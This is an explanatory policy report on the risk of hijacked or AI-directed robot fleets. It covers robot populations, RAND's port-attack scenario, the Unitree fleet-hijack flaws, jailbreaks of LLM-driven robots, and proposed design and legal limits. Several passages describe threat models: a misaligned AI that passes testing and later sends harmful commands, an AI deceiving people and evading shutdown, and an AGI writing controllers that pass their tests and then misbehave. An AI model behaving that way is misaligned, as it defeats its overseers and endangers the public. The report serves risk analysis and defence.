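# Preparing for Hostile Robots That Outnumber People: Proposed Measures and Their Limits

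## The scenario and the number of robots

A robot uprising is a hypothetical event in which robots attack people, directed either by an AI system or by whoever has seized control of them. Fiction writers have imagined such events for about a century. Policy researchers have begun to study them more recently, as AI models improve quickly and companies start to sell general-purpose robots. In the worst case, advanced AI controls the robots, and they outnumber people, or at least the people who could stop them.

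The most direct policy treatment comes from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, liken the world's robots to the arms and legs of a body whose brain AI might one day supply, and they warn that millions of machines could be one software update away from serving an adversary. They imagine an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Ground vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby, while driverless vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports have a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Nothing in this example requires robots to outnumber humanity. It requires enough of them in one place, acting together. (Vermeer and colleagues leave aside the robots that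 an enemy state might build for war. Their concern is with machines that people have bought and let in.)

This report uses "robot" broadly to mean a machine that senses its surroundings and acts physically under software control, including drones and driverless vehicles. A robot need not contain any AI. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) gives the example of robots that a person operates remotely. A fleet is a group of robots that share a maker, operator or software, so that one party can update or command them together. Hijacking means taking command of robots against their owner's will, and the hijacker can be a person or an AI.

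An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. A loss of control occurs when AI systems pursue such aims outside human control, and a system that does this is a rogue AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has projected AGI before 2030. Vermeer and colleagues contrast this with surveys in which AI researchers suggest that it may be further off, and they find no consensus.

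### What "outnumber" can mean

Taken literally, the word means more robots than the roughly 8.2 billion people on Earth. No count of robots comes near that.

RAND instead compares robots with the people who guard against them. Vermeer and colleagues add up mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, and find that the total is far larger than the civilian and military workforce of the US federal government. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a world total against one country's staff, which is somewhat more than four million people, including reserves. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), the United States had 8.4% of the world's industrial robots in 2024, which works out to about 390,000. Factory robots alone therefore do not outnumber the federal workforce, but drones might. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production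 scale up* puts world output at about 16 million drones a year, and if a quarter of one year's production went to American buyers, those drones would roughly match the federal workforce.

So RAND's claim is probably true today if "robot" is defined loosely enough, but it is less clear how much that matters. Machines that outnumber people become dangerous only if something can make them act together. American cars outnumber American police officers by hundreds to one, but people don't see this as a threat because the cars have separate drivers with separate purposes.

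A third comparison concerns AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, rather than robots. More than 300 million people used AI tools each month in 2024, and Vermeer and colleagues cite a forecast that the number will double by 2028. If each of those 600 million people ran fourteen agents at once, there would be more agents than human beings. No factory would have to build anything for this to happen, because an agent is a running copy of software, limited only by compute, the processors and data centres on which AI systems run. Agents are also hard to count because they are software, and a user can start a hundred of them and end them a minute later. One agent could also, in principle, direct many robots. A world with ten billion agents and few robots would have serious problems, but mostly in computer security.

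### How many robots there are

The main counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the robot industry's trade body, which takes its categories from the International Organization for Standardization. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable manipulator, usually a factory arm, with three or more axes of movement. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, at home or at work. The federation's latest figures are in two September 2026 releases, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* and *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. Estimates for drones and wheeled robots come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

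| Kind of robot | Number | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | about 5 million | in operation, 2025 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Professional service robots | almost 250,000 | sold in 2025 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Consumer robots | almost 34.2 million | sold in 2025 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | made per year | Epoch AI |
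| Drones | about 16 million | made per year | Epoch AI |
| Full-size humanoids | about 7,000 | sold in 2025 | International Federation of Robotics |

The rows cannot be added to get a world total, because some show machines in use, others show a year's sales, and the consumer and wheeled rows largely overlap. Driverless taxis also belong on the list, though there are far fewer of them. Waymo, the largest American operator, had roughly 2,500 in late 2025. Millions of cars steer themselves while a driver supervises, and these could reasonably be counted or left out.

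The service-robot figures are also less reliable than they appear. The federation draws them from a sample of 238 suppliers, does not scale them up to the whole industry, and strongly discourages comparing its yearly reports, which can disagree about the same year. It reports that consumer sales grew 37% to 34.2 million in 2025, which implies about 25 million in 2024. A year earlier, the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) had given 20.1 million for 2024.

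According to the same summary, robots for domestic tasks made up 97% of consumer sales. Most of the world's robots are therefore small household machines such as vacuum cleaners, and most factory arms are fixed to the floor. Humanoids, which could in principle open doors and use tools, are a tiny fraction of the total. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the 7,000 humanoids sold went to research institutions and to companies gathering data to train AI models. She said carmakers were trying out humanoids in single or low double digits per plant (*Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, The Straits Times). The 7,000 figure excludes consumer and military humanoids.

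*Former Citi Exec* (Johnivan, 2026) attributes a looser claim to Rob Garlick, former head of innovation at Citigroup, that robots will soon outnumber employees. Factories are far from that point. The International Federation of Robotics counts 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in South Korea, or about one for every nine workers, which is the highest ratio of any country. The world average is 152 per 10,000, or about one for every 66 workers.

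### Forecasts, and who makes them

Most forecasts of a much larger robot population are about humanoids, and most of the forecasters stand to gain if others believe them. Investment banks earn fees when robot companies raise money and when clients trade those companies' shares. Morgan Stanley expects 13 million humanoids in service by 2035 and a billion by 2050, with the cost of each falling from about $200,000 to $50,000, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Bank of America estimates shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, according to The Straits Times. Its 2026 estimate is about thirteen times the federation's count for 2025, though part of the gap may come from different definitions.

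Manufacturers predict larger numbers. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid named Optimus, said in October 2024 that there would be at least 10 billion humanoids by 2040. If the 7,000 sold in 2025 were the whole starting stock, it would have to grow by about 157% a year for fifteen years to reach 10 billion. Morgan Stanley forecasts slower growth, with the stock more than doubling every year until 2035 and then growing by about 34% a year. By the end of its forecast, there would be one humanoid for every eight people now alive. Musk's is the only one of these forecasts in which humanoids outnumber people.

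Epoch AI, which does not sell robots, projects roughly a billion robots in 2031: about 75 million humanoids, 24 million four-legged robots, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. It describes these numbers as a naive extrapolation of production trends. It considers the humanoid figure much more speculative than the other three, which it finds plausible if current trials in surveillance, delivery and logistics succeed.

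The arithmetic behind any such forecast is short. A stock of *N* robots that grows by a fraction *g* each year reaches *N*(1 + *g*)^*t* after *t* years. Setting that equal to a population *P* and solving for *t* gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(P/N)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

If there are 10 million robots at the start and the human population stays at 8.2 billion, robots will outnumber people after about 26 years at 30% annual growth, or about 17 years at 50%. Starting with 20 million robots instead brings that date forward by less than three years at 30% growth, so the timing depends mainly on the growth rate and how long it holds.

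The operational stock of industrial robots grew by 8.9% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. At 9% a year, it would take about 86 years to grow from today's 5 million to more than 8.2 billion. The federation, which has reason to be optimistic about its members' prospects, expects yearly installations to rise only from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year.

Growth rates of 30% or 50% occur, usually in young markets. Interact Analysis found that humanoid output grew tenfold in 2025, mostly in China (*Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited*, 2026). But fast growth is easier from a small base, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would last for decades.

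Wear and the supply of parts both limit the number of robots. If a robot lasts ten years, maintaining a stock of 8.2 billion requires 820 million new machines a year, eight or nine times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes. Musk has said that almost every component of Optimus is new and lacks a supply chain, according to a Bulgarian news report, Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*.

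Buyers may also hesitate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Melonie Wise, who worked at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said that many customers want 99.99% reliability, because a plant running at 99% loses about five hours a month and a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. She said Agility had reached 99.99% in some specific applications but not in general-purpose work. Humanoids in factories must also meet existing safety rules for industrial machines, whereas drones and driverless cars were developed while their rules were still immature.

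Past forecasts give some sense of the likely error. Tech Brew (2019) reported that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics thought China could have 14 million robots by 2030. China's factories have around 2 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). Reaching 14 million at the 2025 pace of 354,000 installations a year would take over thirty years, even if no robots wore out.

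Robot numbers could still surge. The war in Ukraine has already caused a surge in military drones, and robots able to build other robots would remove some of the limits above. Robots may already outnumber the guards, but on most of these numbers they appear to be decades away, at the earliest, from outnumbering people.

### From *R.U.R.* to stages of preparedness

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, introduced the word "robot" and was already about the robots' numbers and unity. Čapek took the word, at his brother Josef's suggestion, from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the play, a company named Rossum's Universal Robots sells artificial workers to the whole world, until they revolt and kill every human but one. Shortly before the killing, when leaflets calling the robots to war are already circulating, the general manager, Domin, explains how he plans to prevent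 a revolt. The company will stop making universal robots and open a factory in each country to make national robots of different colours and languages, so that they hate one another and never unite.

Domin's plan to make robots hate one another is ugly, but his reasoning about the danger holds up fairly well. A billion machines that cannot act together are less dangerous than a million that can, and shared software would let real robots act together. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault affects many machines at once because they share a part, a program or a supplier. The modern version of Domin's plan doesn't rely on hatred, but on mixing robots from different makers in the same fleet.

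He was also too late, and timing is a sensible way to sort the measures that people have proposed since. The first stage is prevention, which includes limiting what robots can do, regulating the AI that might direct them, and providing for safe shutdown, which means stopping a robot without hurting people or damaging vital services. Next, governments prepare with emergency plans, legal powers and tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis.

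Once an attack has begun, responders have to contain it. Containment means keeping a rogue AI from spreading or acting further, without necessarily removing it. Responders may have to attempt this before attribution, that is, before they know who or what caused the attack. Where robots are already doing harm, people have to defend themselves physically. The last stage is recovery, which includes keeping water, power and hospitals running when nobody trusts the machines that used to help run them. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots have taken over much of the repair work by then, there may be too few trained people to restore these services. A government that wants such people after an attack has to keep them trained in the years before it, even though robots do the same work more cheaply.

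## How a large robot population could become hostile

Most robots have no aims of their own, so an uprising needs somebody or something to give hostile orders. The orders could come from a misaligned AI that already runs many robots, from an outsider who hijacks a fleet through a flaw its robots share, or from the people lawfully in charge of them. These routes can overlap, since a rogue AI might also hijack robots that nobody meant it to run. But they have different requirements, and defenders would have to block them at different points.

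### A misaligned AI that already runs the robots

Robots could become hostile without being hacked if the AI system that controls them is misaligned. A company might put one such system in charge of many machines because that is cheaper than paying people to supervise them. The system could behave well enough in testing that nobody notices the misalignment, then later send harmful instructions through the same channel it uses for ordinary work. Copies of one model would probably share its aims, so every robot that the model runs would have the same fault. Vermeer and colleagues compare such robots to an insider threat, the security term for someone who abuses access that an organisation has granted. RAND wrote a rehearsal with a similar scenario, in which an AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies.

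Today's AI probably can't take control from people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Robots make gaining access easier, because the owner of a fleet has already given the AI that runs it access to the physical world. AI may also be getting closer to some of the other abilities. Axios points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, and in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, though that attack involved no robots.

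The weakest point of this route is probably the connection between the AI and the robots. The largest AI models run in data centres, so an operator who notices the problem in time can cut the link, leaving the robots with only the software they carry. This is why the worst case for Vermeer and colleagues is mobile robots with dexterous hands and enough onboard compute to run an AGI, which could keep acting without a network connection.

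### A hijacked fleet

A hijacker has to find a flaw, reach the robots, take control of them and direct them, all before the owners respond. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, got surprisingly far by accident while trying to steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, and he could watch live video from their cameras. The OECD incident entry *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) adds that the flaw let strangers control the vacuums remotely, although an AI wrote the entry's summary.

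DJI fixed the main flaw with automatic updates on 8 and 10 February 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). The central connection that had exposed thousands of vacuums at once also let DJI update them all at once. At least one other flaw was still unfixed on 17 February.

The vacuum case was a common-mode failure, a kind that matters more than ordinary faults. If ten million robots each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously in a given year, the expected number of failures is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10. The chance of thirty or more is about one in four million, so operators and emergency services could plan for these failures quite confidently.

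Now suppose that 60% of the robots share one flaw. If somebody exploits it everywhere, six million robots fail, possibly on the same day. More generally, if a fraction *s* of *N* robots has the flaw, and the attacker can reach a fraction *r* of those before anyone closes it, the number of hijacked robots is

$$H = N \times s \times r$$

The figure of six million assumes *r* = 1, meaning the attacker reaches every flawed robot. Reaching only 1% of them would still give the attacker 60,000 machines, 6,000 times as many as fail independently.

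The average number of hijacked robots per year doesn't show this difference. If the chance that someone exploits the flaw in all six million robots in a given year is one in 600,000, the expected number of hijacked robots is also ten a year, but in almost every year the actual number would be zero. A regulator who judged the robots by their safety record would find nothing wrong until the year they were all hijacked.

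### Flaws in humanoids and robot dogs

The best-documented examples involve Unitree, a Chinese company that makes humanoids and four-legged robots. Its value of *s* seems to be high. According to *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of security flaws, all Unitree models use firmware (a robot's built-in software) derived from the same codebase.

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Finisterre published a flaw that gave an attacker complete control of at least four Unitree models, the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs. They said that an infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range with no human help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* adds a fifth model, the R1, and describes demonstrations in Shanghai in which hijacked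 robots passed the attack on to robots that nobody was using. (Recorded Future sells security intelligence, so it gains if customers are worried.)

The short range of Bluetooth keeps *r* small. Jorge Pena Queralta, a robotics expert, told ZHAW, a Swiss university that has bought a humanoid for research, that the attacker has to be near the robot. Such an infection might spread through a warehouse full of Unitree robots, but it would not cross an ocean unless somebody shipped an infected robot.

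Attackers could reach the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, from farther away. Recorded Future reports that an exposed web interface let strangers locate these robots anywhere in the world and watch live video from any that were online. If the owner had not changed the default login, strangers could also take full control.

The researchers first contacted Unitree about the 2025 flaw in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had meanwhile begun testing a Go2, and Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the police ignored his attempts to warn them.

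The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more ways to take over a version of the G1 in August 2026. Owners had no confirmed update to fix either flaw, though Unitree had fixed a separate fault in its cloud service in July that let people access G1s they did not own.

Other makers' security is harder to judge. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot dogs, finds that security varies a lot between makers. It reports that people in the field widely treat Spot, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, as the benchmark, while Unitree's robots have always had serious flaws that affect the whole fleet. But Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are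 available and affordable, so some of the gap may reflect which robots researchers can get. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found critical holes in the G1 but still call its security architecture the most mature they have seen in commercial robotics. This suggests that other companies' robots may also have serious flaws.

They also found that the G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that those servers are in China and that the connection also carries updates and commands to the robot. The researchers documented surveillance but reported no attacks through the connection. Still, a maker that can update its robots remotely could hijack them without exploiting a flaw, and so could a government that can compel the maker. Vermeer and colleagues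 worry about this in China, where many of the leading humanoid companies are based. An American maker with the same access would have the same power over its robots.

Taking control of many robots is also easier than using them. One person cannot steer 60,000 machines, and a single crude command, such as driving forward, would waste most of them. In the scenario that Vermeer and colleagues describe, the attacker gives a general instruction, and AI enables each robot to work out how to carry it out in its own location.

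*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that robots using large language models to follow general instructions also inherit those models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. An attacker might then get a robot to do something dangerous without breaking into its software. Until such robots are common, a mass hijacking would be more likely to cause stoppages, traffic jams and collisions than to produce an organised attack. This disruption could still kill many people, especially if the hijacked machines were cars.

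### People who already command the robots

The people in charge of a robot army or police force could make it hostile without a security flaw or a misaligned AI, because they already have the authority to give orders and the equipment to deliver them. They would still need enough capable robots, and these are beginning to exist. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only unmanned systems, in what Recorded Future describes as the first recorded robot-only assault of the war. Perlo and colleagues surveyed this kind of warfare in 2025 and found that people still directed much of it and that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat.

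Police already use some of the same technology. *Embodied AI*, a report by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says that spherical robots equipped with net guns have joined police patrols in two Chinese cities, and that humanoids help manage rush-hour traffic in a third. Directing traffic is far from attacking the public, but the report also quotes Chinese researchers who wrote in 2023 that one humanoid has very limited power in an attack but that large clusters could be far more capable. The report urges the United States to beat China in robotics, so the institute has a reason to choose alarming examples.

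A leader who wants to seize power by force has usually needed soldiers and police to cooperate, and sometimes they refuse. A robot refuses only if somebody has designed it to. Perlo and colleagues warn that robots could concentrate economic and political power by making their owners less dependent on human workers, and could even help someone carry out a coup.

The people authorised to control the robots could themselves use them to attack. Most of the security measures that Vermeer and colleagues propose would do little to stop this, because they are meant to keep control in the hands of authorised people. A country could instead require several officials to approve an order to use force, or have its courts and legislature oversee the fleet. If those safeguards failed, the technicians who charge and repair the robots could still refuse to work, for as long as the robots need technicians.

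### What robots need to keep going

Hostile robots would depend on much the same things whoever gave the orders, but some attackers would find these easier to get than others.

| What robots need | A misaligned AI | A hijacker | People in command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | has it already, until operators revoke it | must find a flaw or steal a login | have it already |
| Connection | needs it unless the AI fits on board | needs it at least long enough to take over | own the network |
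| Onboard compute | needs a lot, to act after losing the network | must use what the robots carry | can buy what they want |
| Energy | uses the owners' chargers | uses the owners' chargers | own the chargers and perhaps the fuel |
| Repair | needs willing people or capable robots | needs willing people or capable robots | employ technicians, who may refuse |
| Spare parts | needs factories and transport | needs factories and transport | have stocks, then need factories or imports |

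How much each of these matters depends on how long the attack lasts. An attack that is over in an hour needs command and enough connection to deliver the orders. According to the Hudson Institute, Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic bombers in 2025 with cheap drones that its agents had smuggled deep into Russia in commercial trucks. Those drones did not need recharging or repairs, and neither would hijacked cars already on the road with full batteries.

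Robots need electricity or fuel to sustain an attack for weeks, and people run most of the systems that supply them. Over months, motors and batteries wear out, so the robots would also need repairs and then spare parts. Those parts depend on factories and mines in many countries. Cutting off energy and repairs would therefore do far more against a long attack than a sudden one, but hospitals and households use the same electricity and would lose it too.

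### How bad it could get

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND sort the possible harms into four levels: intimidation, violence, considerable damage and catastrophic damage. Individual criminals could use robots to stalk people or extort money, and at worst could cause a mass-casualty event. Organised groups could run a terror campaign or cause several mass-casualty events. Hostile states could do anything from threatening leaders and their families to waging general warfare. The attackers on this scale are all people with AI tools, but RAND also lists misaligned AGI, alongside hostile states, as something that could coordinate attacks on infrastructure. RAND attaches no probabilities to these levels, so they describe only what might be possible.

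Even general warfare falls well short of human extinction. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined the risk of extinction in another 2025 RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would try, and they did not consider an army of robots.

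Extinction turned out to be very hard to achieve, mainly because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met all of these conditions:

- It sets out to cause extinction.
- It gains control of the physical systems that create the threat.
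- It persuades or deceives people into helping, and hides its actions for long enough.
- It can keep operating without people to maintain it.

An AI would need robots mainly to control physical systems and to survive without people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND report on both points. In the pathogen scenario, an AI would need either human help or "generally capable robotics" to act in the physical world. If enough people died, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", so an AI that killed its maintainers would soon stop working too.

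This protection depends on how much of the maintenance people still do. It would weaken if robots learned to run power stations, make computer chips and repair one another, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to want robots to do at least some of this work. The total number of robots is a poor measure of how close that is, because a much smaller number of robots with good hands and the right training might keep a power station running when thirty million robot vacuum cleaners could not.

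The RAND study covered only human extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. To attack a port, robots would not need to aim for extinction or be able to survive without people.

### Reasons for doubt

Many of the doubts concern the robots themselves. According to the Hudson Institute, fewer than 30% of the humanoids that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025 finished, some of them with human help, and the robots needed several battery changes. Humanoids have probably improved in the eighteen months since. Perlo and colleagues describe another difficulty, the "reality gap", in which models that robots learn in simulation often do not behave as intended in the physical world. Even if an AI planned an attack well, its robots might not be able to carry it out.

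These limits are a good reason to doubt a long war against humanoids, but a weaker reason to doubt a short attack with vehicles and drones, which can already travel fast and do damage without hands. RAND's port scenario relies mostly on such machines.

Estimates of the overall probability are not much help. Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk in March 2025 how likely robots were to unite and annihilate humanity, and Musk answered 20%, or maybe 10%, within five to ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of doom from AI at 10% to 20%, but Axios also quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The Hudson Institute considers it unlikely that robots will gain consciousness and destroy humanity, but robots can harm people without being conscious, as a hijacked car could.

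Vermeer and colleagues at RAND expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and think existing security practices could mitigate the risks if people apply them properly. Unitree's customers could not count on the company to do so in 2025, when it took more than four months after the first warning to respond publicly.

Owners may also have reasons to delay removing hijacked robots. Recorded Future imagines a munitions factory that buys 100 humanoids, finds that someone has hijacked them, and removes them all. Production stops for weeks while the factory brings human workers back at high cost. A manager who foresaw this might leave suspect robots running and hope for a software fix. The more jobs the robots had taken over, the stronger that temptation would be.

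## Limits on what robots can do and where they can work

A hijacked robot can do only what its body and its computer allow. Governments could therefore act years before an attack to reduce the harm it would do, by limiting what manufacturers build into robots and where owners may use them. These limits would also constrain a misaligned AI. They would protect people less from a government that turns its own robots on them, because governments usually exempt their armies and police from rules on civilian products.

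### RAND's three layers

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND arrange the possible measures as a pyramid, with safe design at the base. Makers would build robots that can work around people and that lose abilities gradually when something breaks. A robot that can no longer work would go somewhere safe, such as the corner of a room or the side of a road, and wait for someone to collect it. People would monitor the crucial points of hazardous jobs.

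Security requirements form the middle layer. Physical security makes it harder to disable a robot's safety features or attach dangerous equipment, and cybersecurity makes it harder to break in over a network. The top layer is law and regulation, including liability for makers and sellers, mandatory standards, and bans on the riskiest operations or combinations of features. RAND expects voluntary safety design mainly from responsible companies, so the law has to cover the others.

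Liability gives makers a reason to pay for the lower layers, but it is a weak deterrent against catastrophes. A company worth $1 billion loses everything whether its robots cause $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. An attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach would probably cause damage many times greater than a robot start-up's worth. A government that wants to prevent such an attack has to set requirements before the robots go on sale.

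### Least functionality

RAND's main design rule, taken from cybersecurity, is the principle of least functionality, which means giving a system only the functions its job requires. For a robot, this applies to strength, reach, speed, sensors and compute. Regulators would expect the minimum of each and ask the maker to justify anything more.

Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the grip strength and range of motion of care robots so that they cannot pinch anyone. A robot that lifts elderly people from a bed into a wheelchair must be strong enough to lift an adult, but it doesn't need fingers or legs. The table gives the rest of a plausible design for this robot and compares it with a general-purpose humanoid.

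| Feature | Lifting robot | General-purpose humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | lifts an adult, slowly | lifts and carries many kinds of object |
| Hands | padded supports without fingers | fingers that can use tools |
| Movement | wheels, on flat indoor floors | legs, including on stairs |
| Sensors | short range, to find the patient and avoid people | cameras and microphones that work anywhere |
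| Compute | enough to steer and lift | enough to run a general AI model |
| What a hijacker could do | injure the patient or block a corridor | also open doors, use tools and leave the building |

The lifting robot could still kill its patient, so it would need good security as well. But someone who hijacked a million of them would have almost no way to attack a port with them.

Speed limits matter because the energy of a moving body rises with the square of its speed. China's first national standards for humanoids suggest a maximum of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A Chinese humanoid named Tiangong Ultra won a 100-metre race this year in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 metres per second. At that speed, a robot has more than 500 times the kinetic energy it has at 0.5 metres per second.

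Physical limits protect much better against a mass hijacking than software limits do. A hijacker who controls the software can remove a software speed limit from every robot at once, but if the motors and gears can't go faster than a slow walk, somebody has to visit each robot and replace the parts. However, physical limits also stop the owner from using the robot for something new.

That loss of flexibility is a serious drawback. A nursing home that follows the principle might need one machine for lifting, another for cleaning and a third for delivering meals, where a single humanoid could perhaps do all three jobs. Least functionality could therefore lead to more robots and so raise the ratio of robots to guards. This is probably a good trade, since each machine would be less useful to an attacker, and machines from several makers are less likely to share a flaw.

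### Caps, zones and bans

Vermeer and colleagues want most limits to depend on where a robot works. They would usually allow vacuum robots in homes and offices with few rules, but ban them from military command centres and the Oval Office, where the risk of spying or sabotage far outweighs the labour saved.

The proposed keep-out zones are most relevant to the port scenario. Radio emitters around refineries and storage tanks would broadcast a warning, and every mobile robot would have to carry a receiver and stay away. A hijacker could program the robot to ignore the warning, unless the receiver can override the robot's main computer. The emitters would also need protection from forgery, because an attacker with a fake one could keep driverless ambulances away from a hospital.

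RAND also suggests banning civilian robots from carrying weapons, and banning some large autonomous drones that could do great damage just by crashing. Another possible ban, on fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, would force companies to keep people somewhere in the chain, where they might notice an unusual order. A weapons ban would leave attackers fewer armed machines to hijack, but it wouldn't stop someone from loading explosives into an ordinary delivery vehicle, as the attackers do at the ports.

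RAND also considers banning its worst-case robots from some sensitive settings. These robots combine mobility, dexterity and enough onboard compute to run an AGI. Removing any one of these features would make a robot much less dangerous, and many buyers would probably find compute the easiest to give up, because the AI could run in a data centre instead. However, another RAND proposal would forbid robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources, mainly an encrypted channel for a human controller. If regulators adopted both rules strictly, a mobile, dexterous robot couldn't use a general AI either on board or over a wireless link. It would have to rely on narrow AI, as RAND recommends, but this would rule out much of what humanoid companies hope to sell.

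### Would a ban on AGI in robot controllers work?

RAND's most ambitious limit would prohibit AGI in the software that controls mobile robots, vehicles and drones. Makers would instead use narrow AI specialised for navigation and particular tasks. An AGI would be allowed to help create this narrow AI, but not to build or download a robot controller without direct human authorisation and supervision.

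The general AI models that companies now put into robots show how hard this line would be to draw. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, introduced in 2025, adapts the general-purpose Gemini model to turn camera images and spoken instructions into movements, and a smaller version runs on the robot itself. It is far more general than the software in a robot vacuum, but it isn't an AGI, so the ban would allow it. The ban would probably allow the next version too, because there is no agreed test for AGI and a company selling a new robot would have an incentive to argue that its model falls just short.

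A maker could also comply on paper by splitting the system. A general model in a data centre could send the command to clear the table, and narrow software on the robot could move its arms. An AGI would then direct the robot without being in its controller. The limit on wireless signals would close this gap only if regulators refused to authorise an AI as a source of commands.

Human authorisation can also fail. Suppose an AGI writes a controller and an engineer has to approve it. If the controller is a neural network, the engineer can't tell from its billions of numbers what it will do in every situation. Testing would catch ordinary mistakes, but a misaligned AGI might write a controller that passes the tests and misbehaves later. The engineer might also stop checking closely after approving hundreds of harmless updates.

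Regulators could instead limit onboard compute, because inspectors can identify chips more easily than they can judge intelligence. A fixed limit would work only for a while, because developers keep finding ways to run capable models on less hardware. A chip too weak to run a dangerous model in 2027 might be able to run one by 2032, when the robot containing it is still in use. Regulators would therefore have to set the cap well below the compute that dangerous models need when the rule takes effect.

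### Rules for machines in Europe, China and the ISO

The European Union's Machinery Regulation comes close to requiring least functionality. For machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, a category that covers some machine learning, control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". Control systems must also withstand foreseeable malicious attacks. The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software, and the maker must enable a record of the software's safety decisions. After an attack, these records could help investigators work out what happened, unless the attacker had erased them.

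But the maker defines the task. The maker of a lifting robot might define it as moving a patient between a bed and a chair, which rules out nearly everything else. A humanoid maker could define it as general help around the house, and then the limit would exclude very little. The regulation requires makers to eliminate hazards through design before they add protective measures. This favours physical limits, but makers don't have to remove a capability that customers want.

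Outside checks are also limited in scope. According to the European Parliament's summary, third-party assessment is compulsory for only six categories of higher-risk machinery, including safety components that use machine learning. A humanoid that uses AI to plan its work but conventional software for its safety functions could probably avoid this requirement. Road vehicles and aircraft mostly come under separate EU rules, so the regulation would not cover most of the machines in RAND's port scenario.

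The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but some of the detail will come later. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a new EU law removed machinery from the AI Act's direct technical duties in July 2026. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to put equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. EUROGIP notes that the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them, and that much depends on what the Commission writes.

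Technical standards are supposed to turn such general duties into tests that engineers can run, but the standards for humanoids are mostly unfinished. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a trade guide, reports that the guide examined five texts on humanoid and legged robots from the ISO, the international standards body, and found that none had been published.

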